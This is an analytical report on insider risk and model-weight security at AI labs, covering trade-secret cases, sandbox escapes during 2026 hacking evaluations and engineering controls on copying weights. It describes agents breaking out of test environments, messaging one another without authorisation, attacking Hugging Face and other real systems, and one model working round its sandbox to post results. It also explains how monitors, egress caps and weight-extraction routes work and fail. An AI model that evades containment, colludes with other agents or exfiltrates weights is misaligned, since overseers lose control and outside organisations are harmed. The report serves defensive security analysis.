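Blocking a single storage device may not stop someone from copying files. In a lawsuit reported in late 2025, Intel alleged that a software engineer who was about to lose his job tried to copy files to an external drive, but the company's controls blocked him. Several days later, he allegedly connected a different storage device and copied about 18,000 files.

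A blocked transfer can be an honest mistake, and a company that treated every one as attempted theft would investigate many employees who had done nothing wrong. In this case, the employee was also about to leave, which made a second attempt more likely. Someone who reviewed the first alert within a day could have restricted his access to the files before he found another device.

In early 2026, prosecutors also brought charges over secrets about Google's chips in *United States v. Ghandali*. McConnell describes the case as another insider scheme and credits early detection and prompt reporting to law enforcement. An indictment doesn't prove that the scheme took place or that the detection was good, so this case adds little to the evidence from Ding's case.

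### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Executives used the room to discuss research, future products and relations with governments. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* summarises the allegations, which remain unproven.

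During a sweep on 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a small circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. Its storage was encrypted, so they could not find out what an intruder might have recorded.

Prosecutors allege that the engineer used a workplace productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked how to build, hide and remotely operate a recorder. On 5 October, cameras reportedly showed him looking behind the television, and staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office.

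He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, according to a court filing reported by Reuters. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

Restrictions on copying files would not prevent someone from recording conversations with a hidden microphone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal valuable know-how. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing sensitive work so that each person can see only the parts they need. A recorder in an executives' meeting room would defeat much of this protection, because executives are among the few people who discuss all the parts together.

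Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many unrelated projects. Staff had been complaining about this for years. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with RAND's advice to keep weights on a few guarded systems.

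Broad access also makes each employee's account more valuable to an outsider. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic AI model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and, from there, reach internal systems, including the shared repository. The size and complexity of the code may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

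Openness helps a lab because researchers learn from one another's work, and some choose employers partly for that reason. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. One person familiar with the matter said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

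### Microsoft's exposed workstation backups

Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data while publishing AI models and training data for outsiders to use. Their page on the code-sharing site GitHub included a link to the files, but the link opened the whole storage account instead of only the folder they meant to share.

The account also held backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link let visitors change or delete files. It had been public since July 2020 when Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days after Wiz reported it.

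If one of the two employees had saved a private checkpoint on the workstation, anyone with the link could have downloaded it from the backup. No public evidence suggests that either of them had. The danger came from putting private backups in the same account as public files, so one wrong setting applied to both.

The table compares Microsoft's accident with the copies whose discovery is best documented.

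| Case and its standing | What was exposed or taken | Tool or device | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads of 2022–23 (theft proved at trial) | 1,255 documents, by the government's count | Apple Notes, PDF files and a personal Google Cloud account | 19 months from the first upload | Google searched its logs after learning of his investor presentation |
| Ding's uploads of December 2023 (prosecutors' account) | Further files from Google's network | A second personal account | Six days at most | Google detected the activity |
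| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Possibly conversations; the storage was encrypted | A circuit board with a microphone, in a television's USB port | Unknown, perhaps a few days | A security sweep of the room |
| Microsoft (acknowledged accident) | 38 terabytes, including two workstation backups | A sharing link to a cloud storage account | Nearly three years | An outside security company found the link |

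Google's monitoring and OpenAI's sweep both detected problems within days, faster than in any of the four cases from classified work. One of the two long delays occurred because Google's analysts did not connect a series of small transfers by one employee, and the other because Microsoft did not notice that a link it had published gave too much access.

### Whether anyone has kept a private backup of frontier weights

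None of these cases confirms that a lab employee kept an unauthorised backup of a frontier model's weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks involved weights, but both started from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. Gladstone's and Thiergart's remarks about models on laptops are too vague to count as confirmation. It is still not known whether any employee has kept such a backup.

These prosecutions and lawsuits include no confirmed case of staff making an unauthorised copy of a model, but that is weak evidence that it has not happened. A lab that finds a researcher's spare checkpoint can delete it, speak to the researcher and tell nobody else. It has little to gain from disclosing that staff could copy its most valuable file. The lab may also never find the copy, since an employee who keeps one as a backup does not draw attention to it by pitching it to investors.

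The law also affects which cases become public. The statute under which the jury convicted Ding requires the person to intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and to intend or know that this will injure the owner. A researcher who keeps a checkpoint because she distrusts the official backups intends neither, so she would probably not face the charge that made Ding's case public.

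## Informal changes to test environments that are meant to contain AI systems

Even a lab that keeps its weights secure can fail to contain a running model, for example if a test machine has unintended internet access. Labs try to prevent this by testing models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Staff decisions about how to set up the tests contributed in both cases, though neither company reported that anyone had broken a rule.

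### What a sandbox has to guarantee

Many tests involve an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools it can operate by itself, such as a command line or a web browser. The sandbox gives the agent a machine to work on and limits what it can reach from there. The table lists three guarantees the sandbox depends on, with an invented example of how a small change made for convenience can break each one.

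| Guarantee | A convenient change | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved network path | An engineer opens a connection to download a missing program and forgets to close it | The agent can reach the machine at the other end, and possibly everything that machine can reach |
| No shared credentials | A team gives every test run the same login to avoid managing thousands of them | One agent can misuse the login in ways that affect every run, and the logs may not show which run was responsible |
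| No shared writable storage | Researchers let all runs save their results in one folder | An agent can leave a file that another agent later reads or runs |

A sandbox with no internet connection of its own may still be able to send requests to an internal server that has one. An engineer who checks only the sandbox's own connection will miss this indirect path. Shared storage can also spoil the test, because an agent that finds another agent's answer no longer has to solve the problem.

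Suppose researchers make 200 changes to a sandbox in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of opening a path out. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. These figures are invented, but they show why a lab has to keep testing a sandbox after it first passes. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says that security gaps in computer systems often arise from human error, from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from someone altering a system without realising that it matters for security.

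### Untested changes to OpenAI's tools

Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article republished by NDTV, that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. Three people familiar with the company's practices said these tools included the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their work, and OpenAI did not always test the changes for security problems.

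These informal changes may not have been workarounds. A researcher who alters a sandbox bypasses a rule only if someone is required to review the change, and the article does not establish that OpenAI had such a rule. It also gives no example of a change that let a model out of its sandbox. The three people were worried about outsiders attacking the tools.

If OpenAI's widely readable code repository included the sandboxes, many employees could have studied how they worked. Neither the article nor OpenAI's reply settles whether the repository included them.

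OpenAI told Reuters that it has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, but did not say when the reviews began. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

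### The set-up behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The agents got onto the internet, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI had not given these agents direct internet access. Because they sometimes needed to install software, it let them use a package store, an internal server that supplied copies of public programs. OpenAI says this was meant to reduce outside connections and make installation more reliable. But the store undermined all three guarantees, because it had its own route to the internet, many runs used the same login to it, and agents could leave files there for others to read.

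The agents could start exchanging messages without exploiting a flaw, because the shared login let them write to the store. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws, including some that the software's maker did not know about. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some work required it. A lab could instead install each task's programs before the agent starts, but then the agent could not choose its own tools.

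For these tests, OpenAI also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests from customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes programs that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already used these programs on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests, and its reason for turning off the filters does not explain why. It estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though the older version might not have done as well.

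Some of the 898 test tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and tended to try riskier methods the longer they worked. Leaving these tasks in the test therefore made agents more likely to look for a way out of the test environment.

Staff had several chances to stop the tests before Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, as the dates in OpenAI's two accounts show.

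| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store for messages | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
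| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | Staff rebuilt the store and removed the shared login from new runs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving the store's accounts | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The rebuild had fixed the flaws that responders knew about, but the store still connected the sandboxes to other systems. Some staff had read the warnings, but the people who knew about them did not make their importance clear to those deciding whether testing was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead summarises the episode as a series of missed warnings.

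OpenAI then had difficulty shutting the model down. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked down. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still in light use. OpenAI does not describe this checkpoint as an unauthorised copy, but staff took six more days to find it during an emergency, when it was running on the company's own systems, and a copy that nobody was running would have been harder to find.

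### Approved conveniences and forbidden shortcuts

OpenAI's reports do not support blaming the incident on a staff workaround. The package store and its shared login were part of the approved design, and the company had deliberately turned off the filters. The on-call staff who let the run continue in June made a poor decision, but they had the authority to make it. OpenAI's remark about human error is about computer systems in general, not a specific change by an employee that opened a way out of the test environment.

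The changes that Reuters described might have contributed, but neither Reuters nor OpenAI makes that connection. OpenAI investigated itself and had little incentive to publicise an embarrassing shortcut, although the security company CrowdStrike helped check its main findings. Two other outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, focused on how the models behaved.

Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would have done little about the shared login, because the rules allowed it. OpenAI needed someone to ask whether the approved design was still safe for more capable models.

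A smaller incident had already shown that a sandbox can become inadequate without anyone changing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff told to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way round the sandbox to submit them there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored it with closer monitoring.

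### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems' hacking ability. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox.

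Anthropic made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, which gave them a reason to treat the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, running in Irregular's environment, had attacked a real site after a similar coincidence of names.

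These faults do not fully explain what the models did. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, while a newer one stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' conduct, citing recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. In it, Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

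The earliest incident dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of test records afterwards. If it had checked a random tenth of these runs, it would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six. Checking the test machines for an internet connection beforehand could have revealed the fault in every case.

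Nobody appears to have opened the connection as a shortcut. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation when Anthropic published its account, so the origin of the misunderstanding may become clearer.

Anthropic's wider review found problems closer to those that Reuters described at OpenAI. Models had used configuration mistakes in Anthropic's own sandboxes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. In the spring, the company had also traced an accidental fault in its training to several configuration errors, and found other problems caused by accumulated messy code. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Anthropic does not attribute any of this to people evading its rules.

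AISI, the British government's testing body, had a similar problem with an internet connection that it had opened on purpose. It wanted agents to be able to download tools, as a real attacker would, but did not tell them what else they could use the connection for. Some agents used accounts and services that were not part of the exercise. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI could watch the traffic for misuse because it knew the connection was open, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had no reason to watch a connection that they believed was closed.

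### The cost of tighter isolation

OpenAI removed the package store from the environment where the incident happened. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls. It also prohibits even indirect internet access for that work, except for a restricted service for specific needs. Anthropic wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to check that each task is solvable. It also advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies even if the environment is misconfigured.

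These measures slowed research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, and it had not started by 26 August. A significant number of other workloads had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

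OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely between tasks. The estimate excludes isolation. The increase for a whole reinforcement learning run is smaller than 20%, because the run also uses computing power for a separate program that adjusts the model's weights after the model attempts a task. If producing the attempts took 60% of a run's computing power, monitoring them would add 12% to the total.

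Experts told Fortune that the investigation's computing alone had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has not published a total cost.

Not all of this expense resulted from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, and that another model, Astra, had also raised concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had committed to such measures in an earlier policy.

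Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but that effort began in April, before it knew about the incidents.

Tighter isolation can also give staff new reasons to use workarounds. A researcher whose experiment is waiting for a secure machine may look for an older one that still works. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It is harder to stop someone who does it deliberately to meet a deadline, especially if the approved system is still slow.

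### AI agents as insiders

AI labs and other organisations increasingly let agents read internal files, use staff tools and change code. An agent with this access does not need to break in, so defences against outsiders may never be triggered. For this reason, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat such agents as potential insider threats.

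The memo concerns US government agencies and contractors, but its argument applies more widely. Insider risk includes unintended harm, so an AI agent can pose it without proof that the agent has intentions. According to the memo, many insider-risk policies cover only "a person" or "personnel". An organisation might therefore monitor an agent less closely than an employee with the same permissions.

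Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents under hostile conditions before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm if an agent gets past both. They acknowledge that a model that behaves badly in an artificial test will not necessarily do so in real use.

The methods used to vet people do not transfer easily to models. An employer can check an applicant's past jobs, debts and criminal record, and a good record is some evidence of how that person will behave next year. A model has no comparable history, and further training may change how it behaves. A lab can test a model thousands of times, which it could never do with an applicant, but the tests can still miss important behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got round its sandbox in a way the company's existing tests had not predicted.

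Legal deterrence does not work on AI models either. The threat of prison may deter an employee from stealing secrets, but a court cannot imprison a model. The law can still deter the people who build, configure and run the agent. Developers can train a model to avoid certain actions, but training can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI found cases in which its training process had rewarded a model for getting round restrictions to complete a task.

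Investigators of human insiders often look for a motive such as money or a grievance, but looking for one would not have helped predict the incidents of July 2026. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Both companies' systems had more in common with an employee who bypasses a control to finish a job than with a spy. But an employee may stop because she is tired, embarrassed or afraid of losing her job, whereas OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Some also treated another agent's message as permission to continue, although that agent had no authority to give it.

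Monitoring is easier to adapt. A lab can record everything an agent does and examine its written reasoning, which would be intrusive or impossible with an employee. However, Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning can misrepresent why a model acted.

Employers often give staff more access than they need and trust them not to misuse it. If a researcher lets an agent work through her account to save time, the agent gets all of her access, including permissions her employer granted because it trusted her judgement. A separate account limited to the task takes longer to set up, but it restricts what the agent can reach even if the agent ignores its instructions.

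## Engineering controls on copying

To make a private copy of a model, a researcher has to find the file, get permission to read it, move it off the server and be able to open it. A lab can put a technical control at each step. Every control also slows down people doing legitimate work, and some of them will look for a way round it.

### A register and a central store

At SL3, RAND expects a lab to keep its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and the public service may each have their own copy, but employees cannot make another without approval. The machines that hold the weights do not run less secure software or serve other organisations. If the lab needs to duplicate a whole model, perhaps to open a new data centre, several people must approve each request, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a set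 number of copies, which the lab records.

A register of copies is unreliable if researchers have to fill it in by hand, because they will sometimes forget. The storage software can instead add an entry whenever it saves a checkpoint, recording the checkpoint's owner, the original model it came from and a date by which someone must renew or delete it. Recording the original model helps staff find compressed and fine-tuned versions, which a search for the original's hash would miss.

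These measures prevent ordinary stray copies, such as a checkpoint left in a team's scratch space, provided the store does not release files to other machines. RAND's SL2 already requires that weights not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system".

The main drawback of these controls is inconvenience. A researcher who loads a model 20 times a day will want it on a local disk, and if the central store is slow, she may look for a machine that still lets her save a copy. Fast storage on the guarded servers would remove most of her reason to do so. Expiry dates can lead staff to write scripts that renew every checkpoint automatically, which fills the register with files nobody needs.

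A lab can also plant a decoy. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert if anyone opens it, placed on a poorly secured server that no employee is supposed to use. RAND adds that many experts think decoys are ineffective. A decoy might catch an intruder searching the network for weights, but a researcher copying the checkpoint she works on every day would never touch it.

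### Using a model without reading its weights

Anyone with read access to a model's weights can trivially copy them, so RAND's SL3 denies that access even to authorised users, who instead work through an interface that makes the weights hard to extract. RAND suggests three ways to arrange this, which the security team can reject or add to.

| Arrangement | What a researcher can do | What limits copying |
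|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Run the model or fine-tune it through a fixed set of commands | The security team has checked that the commands are hard to misuse for extracting the weights |
| Metered server | Run any code on the weights | A cap on everything the server sends out, for example 1% of the weights' size per year |
| Isolated room | Run any code and see unlimited output | No network, disabled ports, and checks that no storage device enters or leaves |

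Approved functions are harder to design than they look, because even a limited one can leak the model's weights. If a command returns one weight at a time, a program could call it a million times a second and collect a trillion weights in under 12 days. Fine-tuning can also leak weights. It works by reducing a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and researchers often want to define that score themselves. A researcher could define the loss as "the value of weight number 5,000", and the program would report that value.

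The metered server allows more freedom but limits how much data a researcher can take away. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher. Suppose she wants to study how a model processes text, and records 10,000 internal values at each of 100 layers for every token, at two bytes per value. Each token produces two megabytes, so her quota runs out after 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text. She would have to do the analysis on the server and take away only the results.

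A researcher who cannot get enough data quota for an experiment may ask a colleague for some of his, or repeat the experiment on a smaller model that the lab does not need to guard. Using the smaller model may suit everyone, but sharing quota weakens the control, because the log then records two people using modest amounts of data when one person is collecting all of it.

A lab that sets a quota for each person also needs a cap on the total. One researcher taking a gigabyte a month would need almost 42 years to remove the 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model. RAND suggests limiting the number of people with quotas to about 50, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove that version in ten months. Fifty quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far above RAND's other example of 1% of the weights' size. RAND offers both figures as illustrations.

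The isolated room suits the most flexible research, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND also expects that confirming nobody is carrying a digital device will become harder.

### A second person's approval

Two-person authorisation stops an employee, or an intruder using one employee's account, from copying a model alone. At SL3, RAND also applies it to changes to sensitive code, because someone who can rewrite the interface can make it release the weights. The rule fails if the software has an emergency option that skips the approval, or if staff can edit the files directly. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to sensitive code takes effect. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it the same night.

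The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography, by splitting a key between two people. If the key is 58, the system picks a random number, such as 83, for one person and gives the other 75. The two numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Someone who knows only the 83 learns nothing about the key, because every key from 00 to 99 is still equally likely. Real keys are much longer, but the principle is the same.

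Approval takes two people's time. If 30 researchers each make four requests a day and a proper check takes five minutes, reviewers will spend ten hours a day on them. They will soon start approving requests without reading them, or a busy reviewer may lend a colleague his login. A lab can avoid much of this by requiring a second person's approval only for rare and serious actions, such as copying a whole model or changing the interface. The reviewer also has to understand the request, as the case of Wen Ho Lee's tapes showed.

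RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether the number of people with access should fall to the low tens. RAND's own SL3 limits vary by type of access, allowing 100 people to use the metered server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies.

Giving fewer people access reduces risk. If each person had a 0.5% chance a year of misusing their access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such event would be about 10% for 20 people and 39% for 100, by the same formula as for stray copies. But an event on the metered server would expose far less than one involving a person who can copy the whole file. Restrictive interfaces therefore ease the dispute, though not for an expert who doubts that they work. The labs' experience with these interfaces is mostly unpublished.

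### Capping what leaves the network

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that through the network, whatever method they used. The cap applies to all data, regardless of content. Data loss prevention software, by contrast, has to recognise sensitive data, which is why Linwei Ding could allegedly evade Google's system by pasting text into notes.

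A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits, and dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it.

| Route | Speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Drive attached to the server | 1 gigabyte per second | About 17 minutes |
| Network | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| Network | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| Network, limited to 5% of the file's size per year | About 13 kilobits per second | 20 years |

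The last row uses RAND's example of a limit for SL4, which applies to the combined total for all connections out of the protected area. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance with cables that cannot carry more, so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. If each weight takes one byte, a four-bit version is half the size and would take 46 days to send over the one-megabit connection. Many large models also have specialised parts, only some of which process any given token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the four-bit version would take less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

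The cap on outgoing data also has to apply to the total across all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an attacker takes control of 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, which a limit on individual machines might well allow.

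RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A research server that returns graphs and test scores can work under a tight cap, but a popular public service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so a cap high enough for its customers could let a whole model through within days.

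### Hidden data and shorter answers

An intruder who controls the servers of a public AI service could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking replies to customers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose a way to limit this. A language model's software chooses each token partly at random, but it calculates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have chosen.

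In their design, a separate trusted server repeats the calculation and looks for tokens that the model would have been unlikely to produce. Tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change an honest result, which leaves an attacker a little room to hide data. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. For a one-terabyte model and a service sending a terabyte a day, the theft would then take more than 200 days instead of one. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which fits this result only if it means gigabytes.)

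The false-positive rate matters because each false alarm gives staff a reason to ignore the next one. The paper's abstract reports a rate below 1%, but its introduction reports 0.01%. At a million checks a day, the first figure allows up to 10,000 false alarms, while the second means about 100. The checking server also needs the weights, so the defence adds another official copy for the lab to protect.

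A lab could instead shrink the replies so that a tighter cap still meets customers' needs. Text usually compresses much better than weights. A 600-token reply is up to about 10,000 bits uncompressed. In the 2026 study, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model with topic-specific add-ons to compress replies to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. Under the 13-kilobit limit, a lab could then send about 13 such replies a second instead of one. On competition mathematics, asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly reduced them to 3% or 4% of their original size, with little effect on accuracy.

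Another experiment limited the transfer to ten bits. A small model outside the protected area attempted a problem, asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revised its answer. On the harder benchmarks, this corrected between 7% and 38% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger one had solved.

These results are less impressive than they first appear, because in the main experiment the stronger model was given the correct answer, which it would not have in normal use. Much of the improvement also came from the small model checking its own work. On a set of basic Python tasks, it corrected 38% of its mistakes with the stronger model's help and 36% when it answered its own questions. The method is untested on open-ended work such as giving advice. Customers who received poor answers would press the lab to make exceptions and give them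 direct access to the stronger model. Better compression could also let a thief extract more of the model's knowledge within the same cap.

### Drives inside the boundary

A network cap does not slow copying to a portable drive attached to a server inside the boundary. The copy would take 17 minutes even if the cap were zero.

A lab also needs physical controls. At SL3, RAND expects software to disable USB ports for unapproved devices and staff to search the premises for such devices about once a month. At SL4, the lab removes the ports or fills them with epoxy resin, and bans phones, laptops and memory sticks from the area around the weights. SL5 adds frequent inspections of the equipment for drill holes and replaced cables, and prohibits anyone from working on the system alone.

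These rules slow repairs. When a server fails, a technician may want to connect a diagnostic device or copy its logs to a memory stick. RAND's SL5 forbids connecting external devices to the isolated network, even while an important service is down. A lab without an approved repair method will be tempted to grant an exception during the first serious failure, and that exception may become routine.

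Server drives fail and need replacing. A technician who removes a faulty drive has a good reason to carry it out of the room, and it may still hold readable weights. The lab can destroy old drives on site or encrypt all data written to its drives.

### Encryption and separately held keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a short secret number called a key. At SL2, RAND requires 256-bit encryption for stored weights, with the keys in a separate key management system. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is impractical. Someone who copies the encrypted file can't use the weights without also obtaining the key or a decrypted copy.

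Encrypting stored weights protects copies on a discarded disk or in a forgotten snapshot, provided the weights were encrypted when they were saved there. It protects much less against someone who works with the model. An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and anyone who controls the server can then read them from its memory. The key system will also release the key to a researcher's account if she has permission to load the model.

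Encryption usually causes little trouble until a login expires in the middle of a long job. An engineer who has lost a night's work this way may copy the key into the program so that it can restart by itself, or save a decrypted copy of the weights on the server to avoid waiting for the key system. Either shortcut lets anyone who later gets into that server read the weights. Giving automated jobs their own short-lived permissions would make both shortcuts unnecessary.

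Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the weights when they have to be readable, keeping data encrypted except inside a verified processor. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip. When the chip starts, it calculates hashes of its control software and signs them with this key. The lab can check the signature before sending any encrypted weights, and the chip then decrypts them in a protected area that even the server's administrator cannot read. RAND would allow only audited, signed code to run there, and that code could release the model's answers but never its weights or the key.

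RAND's experts disagreed about many other measures but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. It was not ready for production use on graphics processors in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For example, important protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the server's main processor, and vendors did not claim that their commercial products could withstand physical attacks.

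Signed code can also leak data when an attacker combines several approved operations. For example, one operation that copies a block of memory and another that sends out whatever is in a certain location could together release the weights, though each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or merging them into larger units that the lab has verified as a whole. Either approach makes experiments harder to change. Debugging is also harder because engineers can no longer look into the chip's memory to find out what went wrong, so they are likely to ask for a few unprotected machines for testing. These would be safe only if the real weights never reached them.

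A lab cannot add the missing features to chips it already owns. Manufacturers need years to develop these features, so the draft standard urges labs to state their requirements while the chips are still being designed. RAND proposed going further at SL5, with a sealed device that permanently stores the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

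### Deleting copies by destroying the key

If every copy of a checkpoint is encrypted with the same key, the lab can make them all unreadable by destroying that key, without having to find them first. This would work for the private checkpoint that survives in 30 days of snapshots, or on a drive in a desk drawer, as long as those copies are encrypted with that key too. It would not affect weights that somebody has already decrypted, and the encrypted copies would stay readable to anyone with a second copy of the key.

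Each checkpoint needs its own key, or the lab cannot delete one without losing the others. The lab also has to know where its keys are. RAND's SL5 forbids any alternative way of recovering them, which removes the "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts at lower levels. If the lab loses a key under this rule, it loses the data for good.

A rule against key recovery creates a risk like the one in Daejeon, where officials lost files in a fire because they had no backup. A lab could keep encrypted copies of its best model in several cities and still lose them all by losing one key. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, and under such a rule, keeping that promise would depend on never losing a key. Splitting the key among three people, any two of whom could rebuild it, would reduce the risk without letting one person act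 alone.

Researchers who distrust the key system may keep a decrypted spare copy of a checkpoint. Regular tests in which staff restore a checkpoint from its encrypted backup would give them some evidence that they don't need the spare.

### Tracing a copy that has escaped

A developer that gives each recipient a slightly different version of a model can compare a leaked file with its records to find out whose copy it was. Six hidden bits are enough to distinguish 64 recipients. The watermark that Mistral reported in its leaked model may have served to identify the recipient.

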